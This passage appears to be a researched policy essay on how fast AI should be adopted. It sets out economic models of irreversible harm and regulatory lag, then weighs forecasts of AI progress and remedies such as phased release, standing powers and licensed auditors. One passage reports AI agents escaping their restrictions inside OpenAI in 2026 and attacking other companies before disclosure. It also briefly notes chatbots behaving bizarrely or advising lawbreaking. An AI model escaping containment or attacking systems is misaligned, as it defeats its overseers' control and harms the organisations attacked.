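- δ is the damage per unit of quality, so a stuck sector causes damage of δ*Q*ₙ a year.
- *g*ₒ and *g*ₙ are the yearly growth rates of the two qualities.
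- ρ is the discount rate, the rate at which people value future output less than present output.
- μ is the current belief that a disaster will ever happen.
- λ is the arrival rate, roughly the chance per year of a disaster if one is coming.
- η is the chance that the sector will be stuck.

The left side is the yearly gain from adopting. The right side is the chance of a disaster in the coming year, times the chance of being stuck, times the loss from being stuck forever. The condition applies when damage is at least as large as the new technology's output (δ ≥ α).

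Suppose the old technology has a quality of 1 and the new one 1.2, the advantage is 1 and the damage is 2. The discount rate is 5 percent, and the old technology grows by 1 percent a year and the new one by 3 percent. The believed probability of a disaster is 0.2, and the arrival rate is 0.05.

- The yearly gain is 1.2 − 1 = 0.2.
- The chance of a disaster in the coming year is 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01.
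- A stuck sector gives up the old technology's output, which is worth 1/(0.05 − 0.01) = 25 today.
- It also causes damage that exceeds its own output by 1.2 a year, which is worth 1.2/(0.05 − 0.03) = 60 today.

The loss from being stuck is therefore 85, and the expected loss is 0.01 × 85 × η = 0.85η a year. Adoption is worthwhile only if 0.2 > 0.85η, so the chance of being stuck, η, must be below about 24 percent.

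### Why faster growth can justify slower adoption

If the new technology grows by 4 percent a year instead of 3, the second part of the loss doubles to 1.2/(0.05 − 0.04) = 120. The total loss is then 145, so adoption is worthwhile only if the chance of being stuck is below about 14 percent. At 4.9 percent growth, that chance would have to be below 2 percent.

In this model, a better technology offers greater benefits but also does more damage. A program that writes more convincing text, for example, also writes more convincing disinformation. Faster growth also makes the distant future matter more, so a short delay sacrifices relatively little. In the early years, faster growth can still speed up adoption because the new technology pulls further ahead of the old one, but eventually the greater danger outweighs that advantage.

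The result depends heavily on damage growing with quality. Acemoglu and Lensman's *Online Appendix* (2024) also considers fixed damage. If damage in the example above stayed at its initial 2.4 a year, the new technology would become worth using despite the damage after about 39 years at 3 percent growth, or 28 years at 4 percent. A stuck sector would have net losses only until then. By the appendix's formula, adoption would be worthwhile if the chance of being stuck was below about 70 percent at 3 percent growth, or 84 percent at 4 percent. Faster growth also favors faster adoption if damage grows but is small compared with output.

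Acemoglu and Lensman think many of the dangers of AI grow with its capabilities. This is plausible for cyberattacks, but less obvious for a hiring program that rejects the wrong applicants, since a more capable one might make fewer mistakes.

Acemoglu and Lensman also worked out how fast a whole economy should adopt a new technology. They assumed that half the sectors would be stuck after a disaster and that damage would range from one to five times output. If the old technology grows by 2 percent a year, full adoption should take about 40 years when the new one grows by 2.6 percent, and almost 60 years when it grows by 3.8 percent. They present these numbers as an illustration, and nobody has measured the chance of being stuck.

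### Why firms adopt too soon

A firm counts only the damage it expects to bear. Suppose the firm in the first example bears half of the damage, so its damage equals its output instead of being twice as large. The only loss it counts is then the 25 from giving up the old technology. The firm adopts if 0.2 > 0.25η, which means the chance of being stuck, η, must be below 80 percent. For society as a whole, the limit was 24 percent.

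A tax on using the technology could correct this. The right tax equals the expected damage that the firm ignores. If the chance of being stuck is 50 percent, that is:

0.01 × 0.5 × (2 − 1) × 1.2/(0.05 − 0.03) = 0.3 a year

The tax exceeds the firm's yearly gain of 0.2, so the firm waits. The government could lower the tax as people became more confident, but it would also have to raise the tax as the technology and its potential damage grew.

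The right tax differs between sectors, and a single rate can fail. Disinformation may do great damage to a democracy while earning money for social media companies, so the most dangerous sector could be the first to adopt the technology under any single rate. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a regulatory sandbox can help by letting low-damage sectors adopt freely while high-damage sectors have to wait until a set date. Officials still need to know roughly which sectors are dangerous.

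Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, find that taxes are not enough when developers and officials disagree about the risk, because officials cannot observe what developers believe. They propose that the regulator either allow an immediate release or require a limited trial, and use the trial's results to approve or withdraw the product.

### Gans's reply: people learn about harm through use

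Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the danger at the same speed no matter how many sectors use the technology. Gans calls this "lab learning" and argues in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans 2024) that many harms appear only when people use a technology in ordinary life. A laboratory can test a drug or a building material fairly well, but it is much harder to test in advance how chatbots will change the way students study, because teachers and students will adapt to them.

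Gans's model has two periods. Adoption brings a benefit *b* in each period, but with probability μ the technology is harmful and also does damage *d*, which is larger than *b*. The discount factor β is the value in the first period of one unit received in the second. (Gans writes it as δ, which Acemoglu and Lensman use for damage.) If everyone adopts a harmful technology in the first period, they discover the harm by the end of that period.

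If adoption is reversible, people abandon a harmful technology after the first period and keep a safe one. Full adoption is then worth:

*b* − μ*d* + β(1 − μ)*b*

The first two terms are the expected result in the first period. The last is the benefit of continuing if the technology turns out to be safe. The total is positive if:

μ < (1 + β)*b*/(*d* + β*b*)

With a benefit *b* of 1, damage *d* of 4 and a discount factor of 0.9, adoption is worthwhile up to a harm probability of 1.9/4.9, or about 0.39. Without any learning, it would be worthwhile only below *b*/*d*, which is 0.25. At a harm probability of 0.3, people should expect to lose 0.2 in the first period but gain 0.63 in the second.

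The January 2024 draft has a minus sign in the denominator, which would raise the limit to 0.61. This must be a mistake, because the expected total is already negative at a probability of 0.5 (1 − 2 + 0.45 = −0.55).

If adoption is irreversible, people have a reason to start smaller. Let *x* be the share of possible uses they adopt in the first period. If the technology is harmful, they discover it with probability *x*, but they are then stuck with those uses. If no harm appears, they adopt fully in the second period. The expected total is:

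*x*(*b* − μ*d*) + β[(1 − μ*x*)*b* − μ(1 − *x*)*d*] − βμ*x*²(*d* − *b*)

The first part covers the first period. The middle part covers full adoption after no harm has appeared, including the possibility that harm is there but unnoticed. The last part is the loss when people discover the harm and are stuck. A small increase in *x* changes the total at the rate:

*b* − μ*d* + βμ(*d* − *b*)(1 − 2*x*)

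Full adoption is best if this is still at least zero when *x* = 1, which requires:

μ ≤ *b*/[*d* + β(*d* − *b*)]

With the same numbers, the limit is 1/6.7, or about 0.15. Just above it, the best share is the one at which the rate of change is zero:

*x* = ½ + (*b* − μ*d*)/[2βμ(*d* − *b*)]

If the probability of harm is 0.2, people should adopt 69 percent of possible uses in the first period. The formula in the draft gives 94 percent, which does not follow from its equation for the total. Above a harm probability of about 0.29, partial adoption has a negative expected total and is no longer worthwhile.

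| Probability of harm | Best first-period adoption if reversible | If irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Full | Full |
| 0.20 | Full | 69% |
| 0.27 | Full | 45% |
| 0.35 | Full | None |
| 0.45 | None | None |

At 0.27, adoption would not be worthwhile without learning, but with learning, people should adopt almost half of the uses even though they could not withdraw them. Irreversibility is therefore not always a reason to wait, because if harm appears only in use, people would learn nothing by waiting.

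Gans (2025), published under the same title in *Economic Policy*, keeps the general conclusion that learning through use favors faster adoption, especially when adoption is reversible. The journal's summary for general readers, *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, applies this to the 2023 open letter that asked AI developers to pause for at least six months. A pause makes sense if people can use it to learn about the harms. *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans 2024), a commentary, recommends more small-scale experiments to find harms while it is still possible to limit the damage.

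The history of asbestos is a strong objection to Gans's assumption that full use reveals harm within one period. A slow disease can go unnoticed for decades unless somebody looks for it, and the British asbestos industry operated for 49 years before anyone made a comprehensive study of its workers.

### Where oversight enters

Neither model includes a slow regulator, so applying them to oversight requires interpretation. Monitoring, such as inspections, incident reports and medical studies, helps people discover harm sooner. Enforcement helps them stop using the technology once they know it is harmful, which lowers the chance that they get stuck with it.

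If officials in Gans's model discover harm with probability *s* after full adoption, and succeed in withdrawing the technology with probability *r*, they stop the harm with probability *s* × *r*. When both are 1, full adoption beats no adoption up to a harm probability of 0.39, as before. The limit falls to 0.25 if either is zero. If both are one half, it is only about 0.27, because officials stop the harm just a quarter of the time. In this version, good monitoring and the power to act are each worth little without the other. The comparison leaves out partial adoption, which can be better than either choice.

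Acemoglu and Lensman's model can be changed to include a lag in years. In their version, a sector either switches back immediately or is stuck forever. Suppose instead that every sector is stuck until a regulator makes it switch, *L* years after the disaster. With the numbers from the first example, the loss is:

25 × (1 − *e*^(−0.04*L*)) + 60 × (1 − *e*^(−0.02*L*))

| Years until sectors switch back | Loss after a disaster | Expected loss per year (1% chance) | Is the gain of 0.2 worth it? |
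|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | 0.02 | Yes |
| 5 | 10.2 | 0.10 | Yes |
| 8 | 15.7 | 0.16 | Yes |
| 12 | 22.3 | 0.22 | No |
| Never | 85 | 0.85 | No |

Adoption is worthwhile if the lag is shorter than about 10.5 years. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which took nearly eight years on average to write a standard, would be fast enough if it started at once and employers obeyed immediately. Congress would be too slow if it took 12 years, the time from the Senate committee's criticism of the first steamboat law to the passage of the second. The 10.5-year threshold comes from invented numbers, so it is not a deadline for any real technology. But the example shows how the same technology can be worth adopting in a country with quick regulators and not in one with slow regulators.

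A finite lag also removes most of the paradox about growth. If the new technology grows by 4 percent instead of 3, the longest acceptable lag falls only from about 10.5 to 10.2 years, because the damage has little time to grow before sectors switch back.

The lag in this calculation runs from when the damage starts to when use of the technology ends. If officials take six years to notice the harm and another five to act, the total of eleven years is too long, even though either delay alone would be acceptable.

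In Gans's original model, cutting the damage from 4 to 2 also raises the limit for full adoption, from 0.39 to 0.66 if adoption is reversible and from 0.15 to 0.34 if it is not. Gans mentions cybersecurity and support for displaced workers as ways to reduce the damage. He adds that when harm is less serious, people gain less from finding out about it early.

### Regulators who know less than the firms

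Other economists have modeled regulators with realistic weaknesses. In *Regulating an Innovative Industry*, Callander and Li (2024) study a regulator who must approve or block an innovation whose effects only the firms know. Her problem is missing information, not delay. An established firm sells the old product, and newcomers hope to replace it. If she approves the innovation, the firm with the best new product wins the whole market.

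The newcomers earn nothing unless the regulator approves the innovation, so they recommend approval even when the product is harmful, and she learns little from them. The established firm already has profits to protect, so she can believe it when it recommends a change, but it does so only if it expects to win the new market itself. If every firm is equally likely to win, this happens at most half the time with two firms and at most a tenth of the time with ten. A very cautious regulator, who blocks the innovation unless she receives reassuring advice, therefore approves less often as competition increases, even though the best new product is likely to be better.

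A less cautious regulator, who approves products by default, can make the opposite mistake, because more competition makes it less likely that she will learn from the firms' behavior that a product is harmful. Callander and Li give the example of FM radio in the 1930s, when RCA, an established company, told regulators that FM would interfere with existing stations and television. The restrictions that followed delayed FM's spread by more than a decade.

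Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) come closer to modeling a slow regulator in *Robust Technology Regulation*. In their main model, the developer keeps learning while the regulator's beliefs stay fixed. They describe this as approximating a short run in which companies learn and build faster than regulators can respond. Research is irreversible because nobody can unlearn how to build something.

In one economic model, the regulator doesn't know what the developer will discover, so the rule that does best in the worst case is to charge a fixed fee, let the developer work without further taxes up to a hard limit, and stop it there. Before the limit, the developer has every reason to stop if it finds bad news. The limit guards against a developer that sees no disaster, grows slightly more confident and continues when a regulator with the same information would stop.

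Koh and Sanguanmoo suggest that the computing power used in training could measure AI's level of development. The American state laws also set a threshold for computing power, but crossing it does not stop the training. Koh and Sanguanmoo would also let the limit change as the regulator learned more, so a regulator that learned slowly would hold back a safe technology for longer.

### Politics, rival countries and irreparable harm

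Acemoglu and Lensman treat the chance of being stuck with a technology as fixed, but in politics it may rise with time. Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, argues that a growing industry gains money, employees and public sympathy, which it can use to block new rules. Callander's example is the cryptocurrency industry, which became the largest political contributor in the 2024 American elections. Officials who wait for evidence may no longer have the power to act on it when it arrives. Faster adoption would speed up learning, as Gans argues, but it would also make the lessons harder to apply.

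Callander makes this argument without equations, so he does not estimate how quickly officials lose control. Industries do not always win. For example, Congress passed the Public Utility Act of 1935 despite strong opposition from electric companies. Callander recommends giving a regulator clear authority before the industry becomes powerful. He also suggests keeping an industry's money, jobs and popular products in separate companies, so that no single group has all these sources of political influence.

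Neither Acemoglu and Lensman nor Gans includes competition between countries. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the new technology improves whether or not anyone uses it, so waiting a year loses only that year's gain. A government that expects a rival to overtake it will see a larger loss. If waiting also gave up an advantage worth 0.3 a year, the loss from waiting in the first example would rise from 0.2 to 0.5, and adoption would be worthwhile up to a 59 percent chance of being stuck instead of 24 percent. If damage crosses borders, a country that waits alone could also suffer from a disaster elsewhere.

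The International Center for Law & Economics quotes Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, as saying that military AI will be a race and that the risk of moving too slowly outweighs the risk of "imperfect alignment," meaning AI whose goals do not fully match people's. The economic models discussed here cannot show whether he is right, because they include neither a rival nor a way for two countries to agree to wait.

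The models also measure damage in the same units as output, so enough extra production can make up for any loss. This is reasonable for a disrupted factory but not for mass deaths. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge the problem and cite the economist Chad Jones's work on AI that could cause human extinction. Jones found that the right choice depends heavily on how much people dislike risk and on whether there is a limit to how much extra consumption can improve well-being.

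This also matters for their 20 percent chance of disaster. They doubled a median estimate of existential risk from AI experts in a survey, about 10 percent, to include lesser harms as well. But the damage in their example is at most five times a sector's output, which is far less than extinction.

Irreparable harm also limits how well liability works. In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, Gans finds that making firms pay for harm afterward often works better than banning a technology in advance, because firms then consider the risk when choosing what to develop. Liability works this way only if firms can pay and victims can collect. It can also drive away useful suppliers, as Galasso and Luo show in their study of medical implants.

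## Whether oversight can keep pace with AI, and what would help

Two well-known forecasts of AI's pace imply very different amounts of time for oversight to catch up. In April 2025 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued that AI would transform the economy over decades, much as electricity did. A month earlier, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research group Forethought had argued that AI could bring a century of technological progress in less than ten years. Both pairs expect institutions to change slowly, but they disagree about whether that will delay AI's effects.

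### The case that there is time

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor divide a technology's progress into four stages. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people start using the products, and organizations and laws adapt. Something limits the speed of each stage, so a laboratory breakthrough cannot transform the economy overnight.

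Safety is one of these limits. Narayanan and Kapoor studied about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behavior, such as who will commit a crime, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. Newer methods can fail in ways that testing misses. The company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in Epic's internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in the tests it was partly predicting what doctors already knew.

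Learning from the real world also takes time. The program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because developers could expand road tests only as fast as safety allowed.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer critics who say that AI is spreading unusually fast by distinguishing access from use. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they point out that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, fewer than 1 percent of its users chose one on any given day. This example also supports their critics, because a change in one product removed much of the barrier. When OpenAI released GPT-5, which switches between models automatically, use of the thinking models rose sharply.

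They also concede that instant release leaves people less time to adapt. Early internet users had years to learn while computers were expensive and connections were slow, but a new AI capability can reach everyone on the same day.

In 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor gave more weight to the possibility that they are wrong. They had argued that recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI with little or no human help, would not produce superintelligence, because the main obstacles lie outside the technology. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, still defended their framework, but only "unless and until" a break such as recursive self-improvement occurs. That November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a research organization that will measure progress toward recursive self-improvement. They wrote that institutions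 need serious reform and that slowing change can provide valuable time, but they still expect human and organizational change to set the pace.

### The case that there may not be

Human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates that AI research effort, measured by how many people could do the same work, grows about 25-fold a year. Each year, companies add about 2.5 times as much computing power for running models, and each unit of it does about ten times as much work as the year before at a given level of ability.

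Suppose AI now does one-thousandth as much research as people do. If human effort grows by 4 percent a year and AI effort grows 25-fold each year, AI will catch up in a little over two years. A year after that, it will do about 24 times as much research as people. It would make fewer than 24 times as many discoveries, because many experiments take a fixed amount of time. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect mathematics and computer science to speed up the most, and drug development and particle physics much less. The calculation assumes that AI can replace human researchers, which is the main point in dispute.

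In one thought experiment about how faster change would affect decisions, the century after 1925 happens ten times as fast. The first atomic bomb falls three months after the Manhattan Project begins, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier.

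The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) took an average of 93 months to write a safety standard. If technology advanced ten times as fast, that time would bring as much technical change as about 78 years do now.

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that we can't rely on superintelligent AI to solve all the problems it creates, because some will arrive before AI that is both capable enough and trustworthy. Some solutions also have to come early. An agreement to share power, for example, is much easier to reach before anyone knows who will have the power.

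### Whether serious harm needs wide adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor originally argued that AI's benefits and risks both come mainly from deploying it. Thompson (2026) challenged this view in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. He accepted their argument about jobs but was much more worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons.

In their reply, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organizations to adopt AI, which is slow. For this kind of risk, their optimism depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from the same tools. Programs that search software for flaws have outperformed unaided experts for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders have still benefited more, partly because they have better access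 to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the balance was briefly much worse for defenders when computer worms first appeared, and that AI could upset it again.

In 2026, AI agents caused harm before their developers had released them. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) gives a timeline of the break-in at Hugging Face. Agents began escaping their restrictions inside OpenAI in May and were attacking other companies by July, but OpenAI did not disclose this until the end of July. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien are campaigners who believe that superhuman AI would kill everyone, but OpenAI's disclosure confirms the central event.

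These incidents are strong evidence against relying on slow adoption for protection from AI that can act on its own. They are weaker evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's preferred remedy, strengthening the systems an attacker would target, because good defenses make a company harder to break into whether the intruder is a criminal or an escaped AI agent.

Other harms, such as hiring programs rejecting the wrong applicants, depend on wide use. Slow adoption gives officials more time to deal with these harms, but officials may not recognize them. Researchers still disagree about what social media has done to its users, whereas investigators can usually trace a car crash to its cause.

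### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

The evidence that AI progress is accelerating became much stronger in late 2026. On November 22, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which gives its record of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text. METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. The usual relationship between computing power and loss would suggest a slowdown. The data do not show how much of the acceleration came from AI, and a lower loss does not translate directly into useful work.

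METR had tried to estimate AI's contribution in a report on Anthropic earlier that month. According to *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic had made two years' worth of benchmark progress in one year, and that AI assistance accounted for about 80 percent of the speed-up. On those figures, Anthropic would have made about 1.2 years' worth of progress without AI assistance.

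METR called this estimate very uncertain. Anthropic had commissioned the report, was about to sell shares to the public, and redacted the evidence METR found most useful. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) raises similar doubts but still concludes that a crude form of self-improvement is under way.

Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI's progress. Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Todd, who was more optimistic about AI's progress than most, predicted that models would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of 2026. They had reached 94 percent by September.

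Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to be slow even if models improve quickly, so test scores alone do not contradict them. Todd's revenue figures are harder for them to explain. Superforecasters, people with unusually good prediction records, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in yearly revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Customers are paying for AI sooner than expected, although much of the money could come from a few heavy users, such as software companies.

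The evidence that AI can do research without people is much weaker. Kapoor and colleagues had agents write research papers, which expert reviewers clearly rejected. The researchers see a growing gap between open-ended tasks and tasks with easily checked answers, where AI has improved rapidly. In a 2026 post about a chart of Anthropic's own work, Narayanan noted that the share of tasks at the highest level of automation was still zero. He also said that many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code but deliver new features only moderately faster. He accepts that AI may soon overcome its current weaknesses in research.

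Some researchers expect a much larger acceleration soon. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo gave it more than 50 percent. Even the lower figure is high enough to justify preparing, and both agreed that the world needs a plan.

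### Whether AI can speed up institutions

If AI made regulators faster too, rapid progress would be less dangerous. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI advisers to help officials, but only up to a point, because people still have to understand the advice and institutions have fixed schedules. They recommend removing rules that make it needlessly hard for governments to use AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to use AI, but more cautiously. New York City released a chatbot that told businesses to break the law, apparently because nobody had tested it properly. Governments that move too slowly can also lose trust. People already ask commercial chatbots about taxes and benefits because agencies do not offer a good alternative.

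OSHA's record gives a rough idea of how much time AI could save. Staff spent about 54 of the average 93 months on research and drafting before the agency published a proposal. If AI halved that time, the total would still be 66 months, or five and a half years. Much of the remaining time goes to public comments, hearings and political review, which exist partly so that people can object. AI could summarize the comments quickly, but the public would still need time to write them.

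Regulators who rely on AI also take on a new risk, because the best models come from the companies they are supposed to oversee. An agency could reduce this risk by using models from several developers and checking a sample of the results by hand.

### Ways to shorten the delay

Using AI would mainly help agencies notice harm and write rules. Other remedies work on different parts of the delay:

| Remedy | How it works | Part of the delay it shortens | Main cost |
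|---|---|---|---|
| Phased release | A developer starts with a few users and adds more if nothing goes wrong | Noticing harm | People wait longer for useful products |
| Head start for defenders | Trusted users get a dangerous capability before the public does | None, but it postpones the danger | The developer or government chooses who gets protection |
| Standing powers | An existing agency can act without a new law | Passing a law | Officials can misuse broad powers |
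| Automatic triggers and reviews | A measurable event or a set date forces a decision | Passing or updating a law | The trigger may measure the wrong thing |
| Licensed private auditors | Government sets the goals, and private firms write and check detailed rules | Writing rules and finding staff | Auditors may compete by being lenient |

**Phased release** works best for harms that appear quickly. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, behaved bizarrely in long conversations. Its developers evidently had not expected users to talk to it for so long, and a trial with a few thousand users would probably have revealed the problem.

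Self-driving cars are the best evidence that regulators can support phased release. American officials allowed the cars onto the roads gradually and could revoke a company's license. Cruise expanded more aggressively than its rival Waymo, had a worse safety record and lost its license, which helped Waymo pull ahead. But phased release can miss a disease that takes twenty years to develop. It also would not have helped with agents that escaped before release, unless the phases had begun with the developer's own staff.

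**A head start for defenders** depends on how long a capability takes to spread from expensive frontier models to cheap models that anyone can use. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls this period an "adaptation buffer." Its length is uncertain, but Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind.

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing in April 2026 to help defenders find and fix software flaws before attackers could exploit them, but that head start may be too short. In November, Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* reported a count by the security firm VulnCheck. Anthropic's public ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed, about 4 percent of the total, and another 4,866 that maintainers had been told about. Finding flaws is now easier than fixing them, and a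 head start does little for a hospital that has nobody to install the repairs. Governments could pay for that work, which would also help against human attackers.

**Standing powers** let an agency skip the wait for a legislature. The US car safety regulator had begun work on electric cars before there was much of a market because it already had the authority. Clear rules can also help an industry. After the Federal Aviation Administration regulated small drones in 2016, the numbers of registered drones and certified pilots rose quickly. (Part of this increase was automatic, since the rules required commercial pilots to get certified.)

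An agency with legal authority still needs people who understand AI. *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026) summarizes a strategy by the research organization RAND that recommends building this expertise in advance, gathering better information about who has large amounts of computing power, and preparing "break-glass" plans for emergencies. These preparations cost money even if no emergency occurs.

Governments can also use broad powers for other purposes. Kapoor and Narayanan cite the US government's decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk as a worrying example of state control over AI companies.

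**Automatic triggers** work well when everyone can see the relevant number, such as the percentage a price has fallen, because nobody has to debate whether the threshold has been reached. After the Flash Crash of 2010, when share prices collapsed and largely recovered within an hour, regulators introduced new circuit breakers, which pause trading when prices move too far.

AI has no equally good measure of danger. The computing-power thresholds in American state laws may soon be outdated. Narayanan thinks a fully closed loop of AI improving AI would be a better target for regulation, because people would lose their points of control over the process. But the developer would know about the loop long before anyone else, and Anthropic's redactions show how hard it can be for outsiders to get the evidence. A rule triggered by such a loop would need to require developers to report it and give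 someone the right to inspect.

Scheduled reviews are easier to write into law but do not guarantee a fresh decision. Congress, for example, has extended the cap on nuclear companies' liability five times. Reviews worked better for recombinant DNA, where the National Institutes of Health could loosen its own guidelines as evidence accumulated. Reviews are probably more useful when an agency can change the rule itself than when it has to send recommendations to a legislature.

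**Licensed private auditors** would do work that government agencies do slowly. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed a version of this in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019). Government would set the required results and license private firms to achieve them, and each AI developer would have to hire one. These firms could update their methods within weeks and pay enough to attract technical staff.

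The history of electricity gives this idea some support, since the insurers' laboratory wrote and enforced useful standards long before most governments did. But the insurers who first paid for the laboratory also had to pay when a building burned down. A private AI regulator would depend on developers' fees and would lose nothing directly in a disaster unless the law made it share the liability. The government would have to be willing to revoke a lenient regulator's license, and it would need its own experts to do so, though fewer than if it regulated developers itself.

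### The danger of fixing the rules too early

A faster rule can also be a worse one. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that regulation creates categories which may freeze an industry in its current form. They give three examples:

- A law may treat all AI in insurance or hiring as high-risk, although some of it only reads scanned forms.
- A law may make the developer of a general model responsible for every use of it, including uses nobody could have foreseen.
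- A law may recognize only two kinds of decision, fully automated and not, which gives companies no reason to invent better forms of partial supervision.

The EU's experience supports their concern, since negotiators had to add duties for general-purpose models to a draft AI Act written to regulate particular uses. A reviewer for Jotwell, where legal scholars discuss each other's work, reads Narayanan and Kapoor as saying that new AI safety laws would be premature and aimed at the wrong problems. That reading goes further than their proposals, which include reporting requirements and protection for whistleblowers.

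Controls can also hold back useful technology. In the 1990s the US government feared that criminals would use encryption to hide their plans, so it restricted exports of encryption software and proposed a guaranteed way for it to read private messages. Court rulings and executive decisions eventually removed these restrictions. Encryption now protects online banking and shopping, which would be less safe if the government had succeeded.

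Strict licensing could favor the companies that are ahead, because they can most easily afford lawyers and tests. Kapoor and Narayanan add that a licensing system would work only if it restricted openly available models, and that governments might need ever stronger controls as training became cheaper. If only a few companies could build advanced models, thousands of products would depend on each model, and a single flaw could affect all of those products. The state laws avoid part of this problem by placing their heaviest duties on the largest developers.

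Kapoor and Narayanan prefer resilience, by which they mean measures that help society withstand harm from any source, such as better software security and screening of orders for synthetic DNA. This approach avoids having to predict which model will be dangerous, but it depends on action by many agencies, companies and local governments. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that American government is bad at this kind of coordination. By May 2026, the federal government had taken little concrete action, even on proposals that people on both sides of the debate support, such as audits and legal protection for safety researchers.

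The harm from a mistake also depends on how easily a government can reverse it. If a duty to report incidents turns out to be useless, companies will have wasted some staff time, and a legislature can repeal the duty without much opposition. A licensing system is harder to abolish, because the agency that runs it and the companies that hold licenses would both have reasons to defend it.
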